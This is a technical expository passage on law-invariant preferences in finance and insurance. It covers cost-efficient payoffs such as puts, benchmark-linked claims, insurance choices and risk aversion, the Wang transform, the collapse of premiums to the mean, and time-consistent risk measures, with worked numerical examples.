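Both contracts have a 36% chance of paying something, and each pays 4.46 on average. At their different prices, buyers of the put lose 20% of their money on average, while buyers of the cheaper payoff gain 42%. The put pays more the lower the share ends, which makes it the most expensive payoff with that distribution. The cheaper payoff pays only if the share ends above 115, so a shareholder whose share has fallen to 60 gets nothing from it.

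An investor with increasing law-invariant preferences who values the put by itself would never buy it, but would buy the cheaper payoff and keep the other 2.43. Bernard, Rüschendorf and Vanduffel (2018), in *Optimal Claims with Fixed Payoff Structure*, point out that fire insurance has a cheaper substitute too. If a fire has a 1% probability and is unrelated to the market, a payment of 100 after a fire is worth 0.95 today. An option that pays 100 if the share ends above 171 has the same probability of paying and costs 0.55. Homeowners still buy the fire policy, usually for more than 0.95, because it pays when they have lost a house.

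People who buy these contracts may value money more in some states than in others. Or they may have law-invariant preferences over their total wealth, and judge each contract together with what they already own.

### Payoffs tied to a benchmark

Bernard and colleagues model an investor who cares about the states directly. The investor picks a benchmark A, such as the level of the market on some date, and specifies the joint distribution of A and the payoff X, that is, how likely each amount is at each level of the benchmark. They look for the cheapest payoff with this joint distribution.

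Suppose an investor in the two-period market needs money mainly if the stock falls in the first period, perhaps because their employer would then cut jobs. The benchmark is the stock price after one period. The investor wants 4 or 2 with equal chances after a first-period fall, and 1 or 0 with equal chances after a first-period rise. A bank offers a contract with these payoffs.

| Path of the stock | Kernel ξ | Contract on offer | Cheapest with the same link to the first period | Cheapest with the same distribution |
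|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise, rise | 4/9 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Rise, fall | 8/9 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fall, rise | 8/9 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Fall, fall | 16/9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Price today | | 22/9 | 17/9 | 10/9 |

The investor can still lower the price by swapping amounts, but only between paths with the same first-period result. Swapping 4 with 2 and 1 with 0 saves 5/9 and preserves everything the investor asked for. Having the money arrive when they need it costs the investor 7/9, because the other swaps that would save this further amount would leave them with at most 1 after a first-period fall.

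The general solution applies the same idea at every level of the benchmark:

X* = F_{X|A}⁻¹(F_{S|A}(S_T)).

Here F_{S|A}(S_T) is the rank of the final stock price among the states with the same value of A, and F_{X|A}⁻¹ is the quantile function the investor wants at that value. The price E[ξX] is an average of the conditional prices E[ξX | A], and the Hardy–Littlewood inequality shows how to minimise each one separately. For a given value of the benchmark A, the cheapest payoff therefore increases with the stock price. If A is a constant, the formula reduces to the one for law-invariant investors.

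This theorem assumes that S_T and A have a joint density. In *Optimal Claims with Fixed Payoff Structure*, Bernard and colleagues drop the assumption by letting investors use lotteries to break ties, so an investor may have to "throw the dice in order to be better off".

The result depends heavily on the benchmark, as one of the paper's examples shows. A floating-strike Asian put pays the amount by which the average share price over the year, G, exceeds the final price, S_T. Someone who holds the put and sells a share at the end of the year therefore receives at least the average price. If the investor names G as the benchmark, the cheapest payoff with the same joint distribution with G is (G − bG³/S_T)⁺, where b is a constant. Bernard and colleagues find that it costs about 13% less than the put. But for a given average, this payoff is larger when the final price is higher, so it no longer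 guarantees the investor the average price. An investor who bought the put for that guarantee should have named the final price as the benchmark.

If the benchmark is the final share price S_T, however, the investor can't save money by choosing a different payoff. The kernel is a function of S_T, so the joint distribution of X and S_T determines the price of X. An investor who wants the put's joint distribution with S_T has to pay 5.57. The model is consistent with this purchase but doesn't explain it, because the investor's requirements already describe the put.

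In this case, the model can simplify complicated contracts. For the Asian call with a fixed strike, it replaces the continuous geometric average with a weighted geometric mean of three prices: today's (21%), the mid-year price (58%) and the final price (21%). The new call costs the same as the original and has the same joint distribution with the final price. The logarithms of the two averages have a correlation of 0.97.

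An investor can also restrict the payoff only in the states that worry them. Bernard gives prices for a market with 5% drift, 3% interest and 20% volatility, where the share costs 100. A payoff with the same distribution as the share costs 101.1 if it is independent of the share whenever the share ends below 100, and 103.4 if it instead rises as the share falls further below 100.

### Merton's problem with a benchmark

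The investor may not know which distribution they want. Bernard and colleagues therefore also solve a version of Merton's problem, in which the investor maximises expected utility but fixes how the rank of final wealth depends on the rank of the benchmark. (Statisticians call the joint distribution of two ranks a copula.)

At each level of the benchmark, the cheapest payoff rises with the stock price. Together with the required dependence, this determines the rank Z of final wealth in every state, before the investor has chosen any amounts. The investor then averages the kernel over all states in which wealth has the same rank, which gives H = E[ξ | Z]. If H falls as Z rises, the optimal payoff is

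X = (u′)⁻¹(λH),

which is Merton's solution with H in place of ξ. If H rises anywhere, the investor first replaces it with a decreasing function, using the same kind of envelope as Xu's solution for distorted probabilities.

For example, suppose an investor with logarithmic utility has 100 to invest in the market of the put option. With no benchmark, they keep everything in the stock, which is worth as much to them as a certain 107.25 at the end of the year. Now suppose they want their final wealth to be independent of the mid-year stock price. The formula gives a payoff proportional to S_T/S_½, where S_½ is the mid-year price. The investor can produce it by leaving the money in the bank for six months and then putting it all into the stock. This is worth a certain 106.18 to them, compared with 105.13 for a year in the bank, so with this requirement the investor loses about half the benefit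 of investing in the stock.

The same requirement hurts the savings investor much less. Their best payoff now depends on the stock's return in the second half of the year, and their probability of turning 100 into 115 falls only from 94.1% to 93.4%.

A stricter requirement is that final wealth must never rise with the final stock price. Every payoff that satisfies it pays its larger amounts in the more expensive states, so its average return is no higher than the bank's. A risk-averse investor with this requirement therefore puts everything in the bank and does not buy a put by itself, even though a put satisfies the requirement.

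### Total wealth and single contracts

The main reply to the put example is that law invariance should apply to total wealth. Bernard accepts this, noting that the theory of law-invariant preferences "only applies to the full portfolio".

Suppose a person's only wealth is a house that will be worth 100, or 0 if it burns down, with equal chances. One contract pays 100 if the house burns down, and another pays 100 if it does not. The two contracts have the same distribution, but they lead to different distributions of total wealth, as the second coin tickets did for the investor. The contract that pays after a fire brings total wealth to 100 for certain, while the other brings it to 0 or 200. If the owner's utility is the square root of total wealth, an equal chance of 0 or 200 is worth only as much to them as a certain 50. The owner would therefore rather pay any price below 50 for the contract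 that pays after a fire than take the other one for free.

The put works the same way for someone who owns the share. Together, the share and the put pay max(S_T, 100), which never falls as the share price rises. The combined payoff is therefore cost-efficient, meaning that no other payoff with its distribution costs less than its price of 105.57. By itself, though, the put costs 2.43 more than the cheapest payoff with the put's distribution.

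This total is cost-efficient, but a typical investor wouldn't necessarily choose it. Bernard derives the utility function that would lead an expected-utility investor to do so. In this market, it is logarithmic above 100 and minus infinity below it. The extreme penalty is necessary because the kernel grows without limit as the share price falls. Keeping wealth at exactly 100 in the most expensive states makes sense only for someone who finds any smaller amount unacceptable, and an investor with a smooth utility function would accept somewhat less there. Rank-dependent utility offers a milder explanation, since investors who overweight the worst outcomes can also prefer a constant amount in the worst states.

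The reply has a limit even when only money matters. If the kernel falls as the stock rises, an investor with increasing law-invariant preferences must never have more total wealth after a fall in the stock than after a rise. The reply therefore applies to people who buy puts to protect shares, a business or a job that would suffer in a crash, but not to someone who buys a put and otherwise has only a bank deposit.

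### Insurance choices and risk aversion

When law invariance applies to total wealth, choices between identically distributed contracts reveal a person's attitude to risk. Maccheroni and colleagues use such choices to define risk aversion. Traditionally, a person is risk-averse if they prefer receiving the mean of any gamble for certain to taking the gamble. For insurance, this means they prefer full cover to no cover when the premium equals the expected loss. But real insurers charge more than the expected loss to cover their expenses, so someone who refuses a policy may only think it is too expensive.

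Maccheroni and colleagues instead compare two contracts with the same price and distribution, one of which is full insurance. If heavy rain and drought are equally likely, a contract that pays 1 after heavy rain has the same distribution as one that pays 1 after a drought. Heavy rain ruins grapes and drought ruins rice, so if both farmers are risk-averse, the grape grower chooses the rain contract and the rice farmer chooses the drought contract. They may still have the same law-invariant preferences over total wealth.

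The paper proves that a person with transitive, law-invariant preferences always prefers full insurance to an equally distributed contract at the same price if and only if they are risk-averse in the traditional sense. Risk aversion implies this preference because full insurance leaves a certain total equal to the mean of the total that the other contract would leave.

For the other direction, we have to turn every gamble into an insurance choice. Take a gamble that pays −3, 1 or 2 in three equally likely states, so its mean is zero. Let the person's existing wealth in these states be the running totals of the payoffs, which are −3, −3 + 1 = −2 and −2 + 2 = 0.

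| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing wealth | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Full insurance | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total with full insurance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other contract | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total with the other contract | −3 | 1 | 2 |

The other contract pays the same three amounts as the insurance, but each one state later, and the total is the original gamble. Anyone who prefers full insurance here must prefer a certain payoff of zero to the gamble. The construction works for any number of equally likely states, because the gamble's mean is zero and so the running total always ends at zero. Maccheroni and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition exists on atomless spaces, where running totals are not enough.

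Most real policies cover only part of a loss. Health insurance typically pays a fixed proportion, and property insurance pays the loss above a deductible, up to a limit. The paper shows that someone with continuous law-invariant preferences always prefers proportional insurance to equally distributed contracts if and only if their preferences respect the convex order, a stronger form of risk aversion. The same equivalence holds for insurance with a deductible and a limit, and for policies that never pay less for a larger loss. These results apply to cumulative prospect theory and ES as well as expected utility.

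Some people always want full insurance but not always partial insurance. For example, an investor who follows Yaari's theory with w(1/3) = 0.3 and w(2/3) = 0.35 gives the best of three equally likely outcomes a weight of 0.3, the middle one 0.05 and the worst one 0.65. Because w never exceeds the actual probability, this investor never values a gamble above its mean and always prefers full insurance. If their wealth is equally likely to be 100, 80 or 0, a policy that covers losses from 100, up to a limit of 10, pays 0, 10 and 10 respectively. It brings the total to 100, 90 and 10, which the investor values at 41. A contract that pays 10, 0 and 10 has the same distribution of payoffs but brings the total to 110, 80 and 10, which they value at 43.5. The investor prefers this contract to the policy because they give the middle outcome so little weight.

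Maccheroni and colleagues also consider people who are indifferent between equally distributed contracts *whatever else they own*. In the table above, such a person would be indifferent between full insurance and the other contract, and so between zero for certain and the gamble. The same holds for every gamble with a mean of zero. Such a person must therefore be risk-neutral and, if they prefer more money to less, must rank all payoffs by their means. Risk-averse investors can value a put by its distribution alone only if they ignore the rest of their wealth.

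### When the worth of money changes

The total-wealth reply works for anything a person can express as a sum of money. A repair bill of 40 that arrives only after a storm, for example, counts as a negative payoff in the total. But an extra unit of money can still be worth more in one state than in another with the same total.

Changes in consumer prices are an intermediate case. Suppose that a person has 100, prices will either stay the same or double with equal chances, and the person can choose in which case to receive an extra 60. Under either choice, the person ends up with 100 or 160 in money with equal chances, so a law-invariant valuation of money must give both choices the same value. In purchasing power at today's prices, the totals are 160 and 50 if the extra 60 arrives when prices stay the same, and 100 and 80 if it arrives when they double. These distributions differ, so a person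 with law-invariant preferences over purchasing power can prefer either one. Someone with square-root utility wants the money when prices stay the same, because it buys more then. Someone more risk-averse than a person with logarithmic utility wants it when prices double, because they are poorer then.

Illness is harder to include. The person can subtract the cost of treatment from the total, but money may also be worth less to them because they can no longer travel, or more because they need help at home. Adjusting the total can't capture this in general, because illness changes how much satisfaction a given amount of money brings.

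State-dependent utility allows for such changes by giving each state its own utility function. With finitely many states, the investor maximises

Σ p_s u_s(x_s), subject to Σ p_s ξ_s x_s = x₀,

where x_s is the amount in state s and p_s is its probability. If the functions are concave and smooth, the solution satisfies u_s′(x_s) = λξ_s in each state.

Suppose the investor who loses a job on tails, where money counts double, has logarithmic utility and 100 to spend. At the coin market's prices of 0.40 and 0.60, they spend one third of the budget on heads and two thirds on tails, so they receive 83 if the coin lands heads and 111 if it lands tails. They choose the larger amount in the more expensive state. Swapping the two amounts would save 5.56 without changing the distribution, but the investor would be worse off even after spending the saving.

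In *A Framework of Multivariate Utility Optimization with General Benchmarks*, Liang, Liu and Zhang (2021) study how to maximise E[U(X, B)], where B is any random benchmark, even the state itself. The utility functions do not have to be concave. Unlike solutions of the quantile formulation, the optimal payoff need not fall as the kernel rises. There may also be several optimal payoffs, or no multiplier λ that meets the budget. Apart from these difficulties, the investor can treat each state separately, but needs a utility function for every state, whereas a law-invariant investor needs only one rule for the whole distribution.

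### Beliefs and needs

An observer who sees the investor buy 83 on heads and 111 on tails can also explain the purchase by a belief that tails has a probability of 2/3, since someone with that belief and the same logarithmic utility in both states would choose the same amounts. Under either explanation, the investor gives tails twice as much weight as heads, whether because money is worth more there or because tails seems more likely.

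This ambiguity is general. For any other probabilities q_s that are positive in the same states,

Σ p_s u_s(x_s) = Σ q_s v_s(x_s), where v_s = (p_s/q_s) u_s.

Both sides rank all payoffs the same way, so no purchase at any prices or budget can show which beliefs the investor holds. In the coin market, the investor might even believe that tails has a 10% probability and that money counts 18 times as much after tails as after heads.

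Law invariance removes the ambiguity by requiring the utility function to be the same in every state. In the example, the two functions are equal only if heads has probability 1/3 and tails 2/3. The investor's preferences are therefore law-invariant with respect to these probabilities, but not with respect to the fair coin's. An observer who assumes law invariance would conclude that the investor thinks tails has probability 2/3. This conclusion is wrong if the investor knows that the coin is fair and fears losing a job.

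Sometimes the observer can tell that utility depends on the state. If utility is logarithmic on heads and a square root on tails, no rescaling makes the two functions equal, and the investor's choices at different prices cannot all fit one utility function and one probability. But the observer still cannot recover the beliefs, because rescaling the utilities and adjusting the probabilities to compensate leaves the choices unchanged, whatever the shape of the functions.

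The same problem arises for someone who has only a bank deposit and wants a payoff that rises as the share falls. They may expect a drift of 1%, below the interest rate. Under their own probabilities, the put is then the cheapest payoff with its distribution, so buying it is consistent with law invariance. Or they may accept the drift of 9% but value money in proportion to 1/S_T², so that it is worth four times as much if the share ends half as high. Multiplying logarithmic utility by this factor has the same effect on choices as lowering the drift by 2σ², from 9% to 1%, so both investors would sell short shares worth their entire wealth and end with a payoff proportional to 1/S_T.

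A financial adviser who has good evidence for a drift of 9% should treat the two investors differently, but cannot tell them apart by their trades. The pessimist is making a mistake and would benefit from seeing the evidence. The other investor has a reason to pay for protection, and the adviser should help them buy it cheaply.

An observer has to use other information to separate beliefs from needs. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which generalises an earlier result by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries that assign stated probabilities to combinations of a state and a prize. For instance, the investor might imagine a lottery with a 2/3 chance of keeping their job and a 1/3 chance of losing it. If they do not mind whether their money doubles when they keep the job or when they lose it, then money counts twice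 as much after a job loss. Since they give tails twice the weight of heads in their actual purchases, the observer can infer that they consider heads and tails equally likely.

Nobody can offer real lotteries over a person's job or health, so the answers remain hypothetical. Analysts in finance usually take the probabilities from data instead. With good records of fires, an analyst could use the premiums that homeowners accept to estimate how much more they value a dollar after a fire, but only if homeowners believe that fires are as common as the records show.

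## An insurance premium rule that reduces to the mean

Insurers also use law-invariant rules to set prices. They have to charge more than the expected claim, because an insurer that charged only the expected claim would eventually exhaust any fixed reserve, as a gambler does in a fair game. Actuaries call the extra amount the safety loading.

The actuary Shaun Wang (1997), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Insurance Prices*, written with Virginia Young and Harry Panjer, derived a general premium formula from four axioms about competitive insurance markets. One of the axioms is law invariance. If X is the customer's payoff and is never negative, the premium is

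π(X) = ∫ g(P(X > x)) dx over x ≥ 0,

where g increases from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. This is the formula of Yaari's dual theory with g in place of w. If g is concave, rare large claims count for more than their probability. Wang (2002), in *A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*, recommends one such function, now known as the Wang transform:

g(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + λ), with λ > 0.

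Suppose a fire policy pays 100 with probability 1%, and λ is 0.25. Adding λ to Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326 gives −2.076, so the distorted probability is Φ(−2.076) = 1.89%. The premium is therefore 1.89, compared with an expected claim of 1.

Wang's example is a contract that pays $1 for every heating degree day (a measure of cold weather) above 1,350 in Chicago in December. Only four of the 22 Decembers from 1979 to 2000 were cold enough for a payment. The contract would have paid at least $124.50 in all four, and the transform raises the probability of paying this first part from 18.2% to 25.5%. It would have paid the last $55.50 in only one, and the transform raises that probability from 4.5% to 7.5%. Multiplying each part of the payment by its raised probability and adding the results gives a premium of $42.70, compared with an expected payment of $29.68.

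The same formula gives the insurer's buying price for a payoff. Buying X means taking on the obligation −X, so the buying price is −π(−X).

| Payoff, with λ = 0.25 | Insurer buys at | Expected value | Insurer sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire policy | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| Heating contract | 19.67 | 29.68 | 42.70 |
| Coin ticket | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Wang hoped to price shares and options with this formula as well as insurance. But people can buy and sell a heavily traded share at almost the same price, whereas the buying and selling prices in every row of the table are far apart.

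### One payoff without a gap

Castagnoli, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004) showed in *Choquet Insurance Pricing* that if a law-invariant premium of this kind has no gap for even one non-constant payoff, then the premium of every payoff is its expected value, and the safety loading disappears. Later authors call this the collapse to the mean.

For a concave g, the proof is short. The insurer sells a ticket that pays 1 with probability p for g(p) and buys it for 1 − g(1 − p). A concave curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on or above the diagonal, so the selling price is at least p and the buying price is at most p. If the two prices are equal, then g(p) = p. But a concave curve that touches the diagonal anywhere between its ends must coincide with it, so g(u) = u for every u, and π is the mean. A payoff with several possible amounts is a sum of such layers, like the heating contract, and if its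 selling and buying prices are equal, so are those of each layer.

*A Unifying Perspective on the Collapse to the Mean for Law-Invariant Functionals* (Liebrich, 2026) gives a short proof that does not need the integral formula. The proof requires only that π is lower semicontinuous and respects the convex order, meaning that the insurer never charges less for a more spread-out payoff with the same mean. For simplicity, we also assume that interest is zero, that π(0) = 0, and that adding a sure amount c to a payoff adds c to its premium.

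Let Z be a non-constant payoff that trades without a gap in any amount, so π(tZ) = tπ(Z) for every positive or negative t. The sure amount E[Z] lies below Z in the convex order, so π(Z) ≥ E[Z]. The same argument for −Z gives −π(Z) ≥ −E[Z], and therefore π(Z) = E[Z]. Subtracting the mean leaves W = Z − E[Z], which has mean zero and satisfies π(tW) = 0 for every t. The insurer can therefore add any multiple of W to a sure amount without changing the premium.

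Now take any other payoff X. If t is large enough, E[X] + tW is more spread out than X. For example, let X be the fire policy, with mean 1, and let W be +1 or −1 with equal chances. For t = 99, the payoff 1 + 99W is 100 or −98. To compare it with X, take any convex function f and draw the straight line through its graph at −98 and 100. Between these points f lies on or below the line, and both possible payments of X, 0 and 100, are in this range. So E[f(X)] is at most the height of the line at the mean of X, which is 1. That height is exactly E[f(1 + 99W)], since 1 is halfway between −98 and 100. X therefore lies below 1 + 99W in the convex order, and

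π(X) ≤ π(1 + 99W) = 1.

The convex order also gives π(X) ≥ π(1) = 1, because X is more spread out than its mean. The premium for the fire policy is exactly 1.

The argument works for every bounded X. If W takes more than two values, we can replace it with its average over the states where it is positive and its average over the other states. The resulting two-valued payoff is less spread out than W and still has mean zero. Liebrich's version of the argument compares the expected shortfalls of the two payoffs at every level. With λ = 0.25, the conclusion fails for Wang's rule only because the even bet W has a gap. The premium for 1 + 99W is 20.5, far above the 1.89 for the fire policy.

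### When the assumptions fail

VaR does not respect the convex order, and it does not reduce to the mean. Suppose an insurer sets each premium at the 97.5% quantile of the payment. The fire policy pays nothing in 99% of cases, so the insurer would, absurdly, buy or sell any number of these policies for 0. The policy is therefore a risky payoff with no gap between its buying and selling prices. Yet the insurer would sell a coin ticket for 1 and buy it for 0, so the premium is not the mean.

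Lower semicontinuity matters for payoffs without an upper limit. An insurer might charge the mean for every bounded payoff and refuse to cover unbounded ones, which amounts to an infinite premium. This rule is law-invariant and respects the convex order, and bounded payoffs have no gap, but the premium for an unbounded payoff is not its mean. The rule is not lower semicontinuous because the premiums approach the expected liability as the insurer raises the cap on an unlimited liability, but the premium without a cap is infinite. This exception does not affect an insurer who sells only capped policies.

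The assumption about sure amounts is mainly a convenience. If Z has a non-zero mean and adding t units of Z to any payoff changes its premium by a fixed multiple of t, Liebrich's theorem gives π(X) = aE[X] + b for some constants a and b. For example, an insurer could charge 1.2 times the expected claim. This premium would still include a loading, but the loading would be the same for a predictable claim as for a highly uncertain one with the same mean. The insurer would also charge 1.20 to cover a certain payment of 1.

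The requirement that Z trades without a gap *in any amount* is more important. Suppose the premium is the larger of E[X] and ES(X) − 100, where ES averages the largest 2.5% of payments. This rule is law-invariant and convex. An insurer using it would buy or sell up to 200 identical coin tickets at 0.50 each, but would charge 200 for 300 tickets, which is 50 more than their mean. Bellini and colleagues point out that convex rules do not generally collapse to the mean without a further condition on how they treat very large positions. This exception is realistic because large trades move prices in real markets, but the insurer still sells small amounts at their mean, with no loading.

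### From premiums to preferences

The reduction to the mean is simplest in a market where no payoff has a gap between its buying and selling prices, because prices are then linear. *Do law-invariant linear functionals collapse to the mean?* (2021) gives the general result that, for bounded payoffs on an atomless space, every law-invariant bounded linear functional is a multiple of the mean.

The theorem of Castagnoli and colleagues needs just one payoff without a gap, but covers only bounded payoffs and premiums of the integral form. In 2005, Marco Frittelli and Emanuela Rosazza Gianin extended the result to convex risk measures, still for bounded payoffs. Share prices in the Black–Scholes model have no upper bound, so neither theorem strictly applied to Wang's use of the formula.

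Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues (2020) removed this restriction for convex, lower semicontinuous rules in *Law-invariant functionals that collapse to the mean*. Their proof uses rearrangements. If π is linear along Z, law invariance makes it linear along every payoff distributed like Z. When Z has a non-zero mean, combinations of these payoffs can approximate any payoff arbitrarily closely, so π must be linear everywhere.

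Liebrich and Cosimo Munari extended the result to quasiconvex rules in 2022. They replace linearity, which is not the natural condition for such rules, with the assumption that there is a non-constant, zero-mean Z such that adding any positive multiple of Z to a position never raises its risk. Liebrich's 2026 proof covers these cases together, because a law-invariant, quasiconvex and lower semicontinuous rule always respects the convex order. It also covers many rules that are not quasiconvex.

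The argument uses only comparisons, not the size of π(X), so it applies to preferences that no numerical function represents, even those of a person who cannot compare some payoffs. Suppose a person's preferences respect the convex order and satisfy a continuity condition. If, at each level of sure wealth, they are indifferent to taking one particular fair bet at every stake, they must be indifferent between all payoffs with the same mean. Maccheroni and colleagues derived risk neutrality from indifference between *all* equally distributed insurance contracts. Here one bet at each level of wealth is enough, provided that the person accepts it even at stakes large enough to ruin them.

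### Shares and options under the rule

The argument still applies to real shares, which have small gaps, because the first step of the proof puts the mean between the insurer's buying and selling prices whatever the gap. In the Black–Scholes market of the put option, the share costs 100, while its expected price after a year, discounted at the interest rate, is 104.08. An insurer whose rule respects the convex order would therefore charge at least 104.08 for the share. Buying and selling it within a few cents of 100 is as clearly inconsistent with that rule as trading at exactly 100.

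Wang deals with this by reversing the sign of λ for assets. With λ = 0.2, the reversed formula gives the correct price of 100 for the share and the Black–Scholes price of a call option. For the put, however, it gives 3.14, while the original sign gives the market price of 5.57.

These are the lowest and highest prices for the put's distribution, because in this market shifting Φ⁻¹(p) up or down by 0.2 has the same effect as pairing the largest payments with the cheapest or the most expensive states. The Wang transform therefore reproduces Dybvig's distributional price. Choosing the right sign for a payoff requires knowing whether it rises or falls with the share price, and for many payoffs neither sign gives the right price.

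Wang claims the match only for payoffs that rise with the underlying asset. In general, he sets λ in proportion to a payoff's correlation with the market. If the market rises on heads, the two coin tickets then have different values of λ, so the rule is no longer law-invariant and the theorem does not apply. But the insurer must now know each payoff's correlation with the market, which can't be found from the payoff's distribution, so the formula loses much of the simplicity that made it attractive.

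Even for payoffs that rise with the share, the match depends on the Black–Scholes model. *On the Applicability of the Wang Transform for Pricing Financial Risks* (Pelsser, 2008) considers a share whose price tends to return to a trend. This tendency narrows the range of likely future prices, but it does not affect option prices, because replicating an option requires trading in response to every daily movement.

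Suppose that volatility is 20%, deviations decay at a continuous rate of 50% a year, and interest is zero. After ten years, the logarithm of the price has a standard deviation of 20% under the real probabilities but 63% under the risk-neutral ones. The Wang transform shifts the real distribution without widening it. For a ten-year call with share price and strike both at 100, it gives a price of about 8, while the arbitrage-free price is about 25. Anyone who could buy the call for 8 could sell the replicating strategy for 25 and keep the difference. Pelsser proves that the transform agrees with arbitrage-free prices only under very restrictive conditions, one of which is that the ratio of the share's excess drift to its volatility depends only on time.

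### Capital held in a risky asset

The collapse also affects capital rules. A regulator can define a bank's capital requirement as the smallest amount the bank must raise and invest in a specified reserve asset to make its total position acceptable. If the reserve asset is cash, the requirement can be law-invariant, as with ES. But a regulator might let a bank hold its reserve in shares, or in foreign bonds whose value in the home currency is uncertain.

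Let S₀ be the price of the reserve asset and S₁ its random payoff. Buying m units for the reserve should lower the remaining requirement by mS₀, so ρ(X + mS₁) = ρ(X) − mS₀. This makes ρ linear along a risky payoff. Bellini and colleagues prove that if ρ is also law-invariant, convex and lower semicontinuous, with ρ(0) finite, then

ρ(X) = ρ(0) − (S₀/E[S₁]) E[X].

The requirement would depend only on the bank's expected position.

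Suppose a share costs 100 and pays 150 on heads and 60 on tails. Bank A owes 120 on heads, bank B owes 120 on tails, and neither has other assets. The regulator accepts a bank if the 97.5% ES of its total position is at most zero. Since heads and tails are both far more likely than 2.5%, each bank must be able to pay in either case.

| Reserve | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 120 | 120 |
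| Shares, to pass the ES test | 80 | 200 |
| Shares, under the law-invariant formula with ρ(0) = 0 | 57 | 57 |

Bank A needs fewer shares because they pay most when its debt falls due. The ES test is law-invariant, but the resulting capital requirement is not, because the shares combine differently with the two debts. Forcing the requirement to be law-invariant leaves bank B with shares worth 34 on tails to pay a debt of 120. A regulator who allows risky reserves should therefore apply the test to the reserves and debt combined, and accept that two banks with identically distributed debts need different amounts of capital.

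Bellini and colleagues also draw a more favourable conclusion for cash reserves. Suppose that two banks take opposite sides of a trade, Z and −Z, and that neither needs capital under a coherent, law-invariant and lower semicontinuous risk measure ρ. Then ρ(Z) and ρ(−Z) are both at most zero, but their sum is at least ρ(0) = 0, so both are exactly zero and ρ is linear along Z. By the collapse, ρ is the expected loss. Under every other measure of this kind, including ES, at least one bank needs capital. For instance, the investor who bought the risky bond for 95 had an ES of −1, but someone who sold it short would have an ES of 5.

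### Ways to keep a safety loading

One reply is to accept a gap on every risky payoff. Albrecht, in *Premium Calculation Without Arbitrage?*, argues that insurance prices, unlike prices in financial markets, cannot reasonably be required to be arbitrage-free. A homeowner cannot buy fire policies cheaply from one company and sell them to another. Ruhm (2003), in *Distribution-Based Pricing Formulas Are Not Arbitrage-Free*, likewise concludes that pricing insurance by distribution usually carries no direct arbitrage penalty.

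This is a good defence for fire insurance but a poor one for products linked to shares. An insurer who used λ = 0.1 in the Black–Scholes market would sell the put for 4.88, and customers could resell it for 5.57. With λ = 0.2 or more, the insurer never sells a payoff below its market price, but asks at least 108.33 for a share that costs 100 elsewhere, so nobody would buy the share from the insurer.

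The alternative is to use market prices for traded risks and a law-invariant rule only for what remains. In *Discussion of Paper Published in Volume XC*, a reply to Ruhm, Venter points out that adjusting the probabilities of the underlying events, instead of the distribution of each contract's payments, produces arbitrage-free prices. For the traded part, these adjusted probabilities are the risk-neutral ones. Bellini and colleagues note that more recent work on insurance valuation requires a form of partial law invariance, which applies only to some payoffs, such as those that depend purely on insurance risk.

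Suppose that a life insurance policy pays the value of a share after one year, but at least 100, if the customer dies within the year. The probability of death is 1% and is unrelated to the market. At each final share price, the insurer can apply the Wang transform with λ = 0.25 to the death alone, which raises the probability to 1.89%. The insurer then has to price 0.0189 units of a share together with a put. A share and a put together cost 105.57, so the premium is 2.00. Without the mortality adjustment, it would be 1.06.

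The insurer can also use the premium to decide what to buy. With 10,000 customers, the insurer expects 100 deaths, but the premiums pay for 189 shares and 189 puts, enough to cover 189 deaths at any share price. The loading protects against an epidemic, and the puts against a fall in the market.

The calculation is harder when claims depend on the market. Suppose that an unemployment policy pays 100 with probability 2% if the coin lands tails and never pays on heads. It has the same overall distribution as the fire policy, with an expected claim of 1. But its expected claim on tails is 2, and each unit paid on tails costs 0.60 in the coin market, so the policy is worth 0.60 × 2 = 1.20 before any loading for the remaining risk. To find this price, the insurer has to know how likely a claim is in each state of the market, which it can't learn from a record of past claims that omits market conditions.

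## A risk figure that is revised as news arrives

A bank or insurer that calculates a risk figure today will recalculate it tomorrow, when it knows more. If both figures are law-invariant, they can contradict each other.

Suppose the loss on a position depends on two pieces of news. The first leads to one of two equally likely nodes, and the second then determines which of two equally likely losses occurs. A bank measures risk by ES over the worst half of cases.

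| Position | Losses after the first node | Losses after the second node | ES at the first node | ES at the second node | ES today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 11, 0 | 1, 0 | 11 | 1 | 6 |

B is safer than A today, but tomorrow it will be riskier at either node. A bank that wants a low ES would pay almost 4 today to exchange A for B and almost 1 tomorrow to change back, leaving it with A and almost 5 poorer.

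The contradiction arises because the worst half contains different cases at different dates. At the first node it contains only the loss of 11, but today it also contains the loss of 1, with equal weight. The daily figures in the Basel rules always cover the next ten days, so successive figures measure different losses and cannot contradict each other in quite this way. The problem appears when both figures concern the same final date, as with a loan that a bank holds to maturity.

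Write R₀(L) for today's figure for a loss L, and R₁(L) for tomorrow's, which depends on the node. The figures are time-consistent if a position that is at least as risky as another at every node tomorrow is also at least as risky today. Beiglböck and colleagues show that this is equivalent to

R₀(L) = R₀(R₁(L)),

as long as the figures are monotone and a known loss has a risk equal to its amount. The equation lets the bank replace a position with tomorrow's figure for it. For B, tomorrow's figure is 11 or 1, and the ES of these two amounts over the worst half is 11, not 6.

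Choosing a different risk measure for tomorrow would not remove the conflict with today's ES. Compare losses of 10 and 10 after the first node with losses of 11 and 0. If nothing is lost after the second node, today's ES is 10 for the first pair and 5.5 for the second. If the losses after the second node are 12 and 0, today's ES is 11 for the first pair and 11.5 for the second. Today's ranking of the pairs therefore depends on the losses after the second node. Once the bank is at the first node, those losses are impossible, so any measure that depends only on what can still happen ranks the pairs the same way in both cases and must contradict today's ES in at least one of them.

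Expected utility avoids this, because E[u(X)] is the average of the expected utilities at the nodes. Whatever happens at the second node adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison.

### One step at a time

A bank can make its figures consistent by computing them from the equation. It applies ES at each node and then again to the results. Suppose ES averages the worst three quarters of cases at each step. With two equally likely outcomes, it is then two thirds of the larger loss plus one third of the smaller.

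| Losses after the first node | Losses after the second node | Figures at the nodes | Figure today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 6 | 3, 0 | 8 and 2 | 6 |
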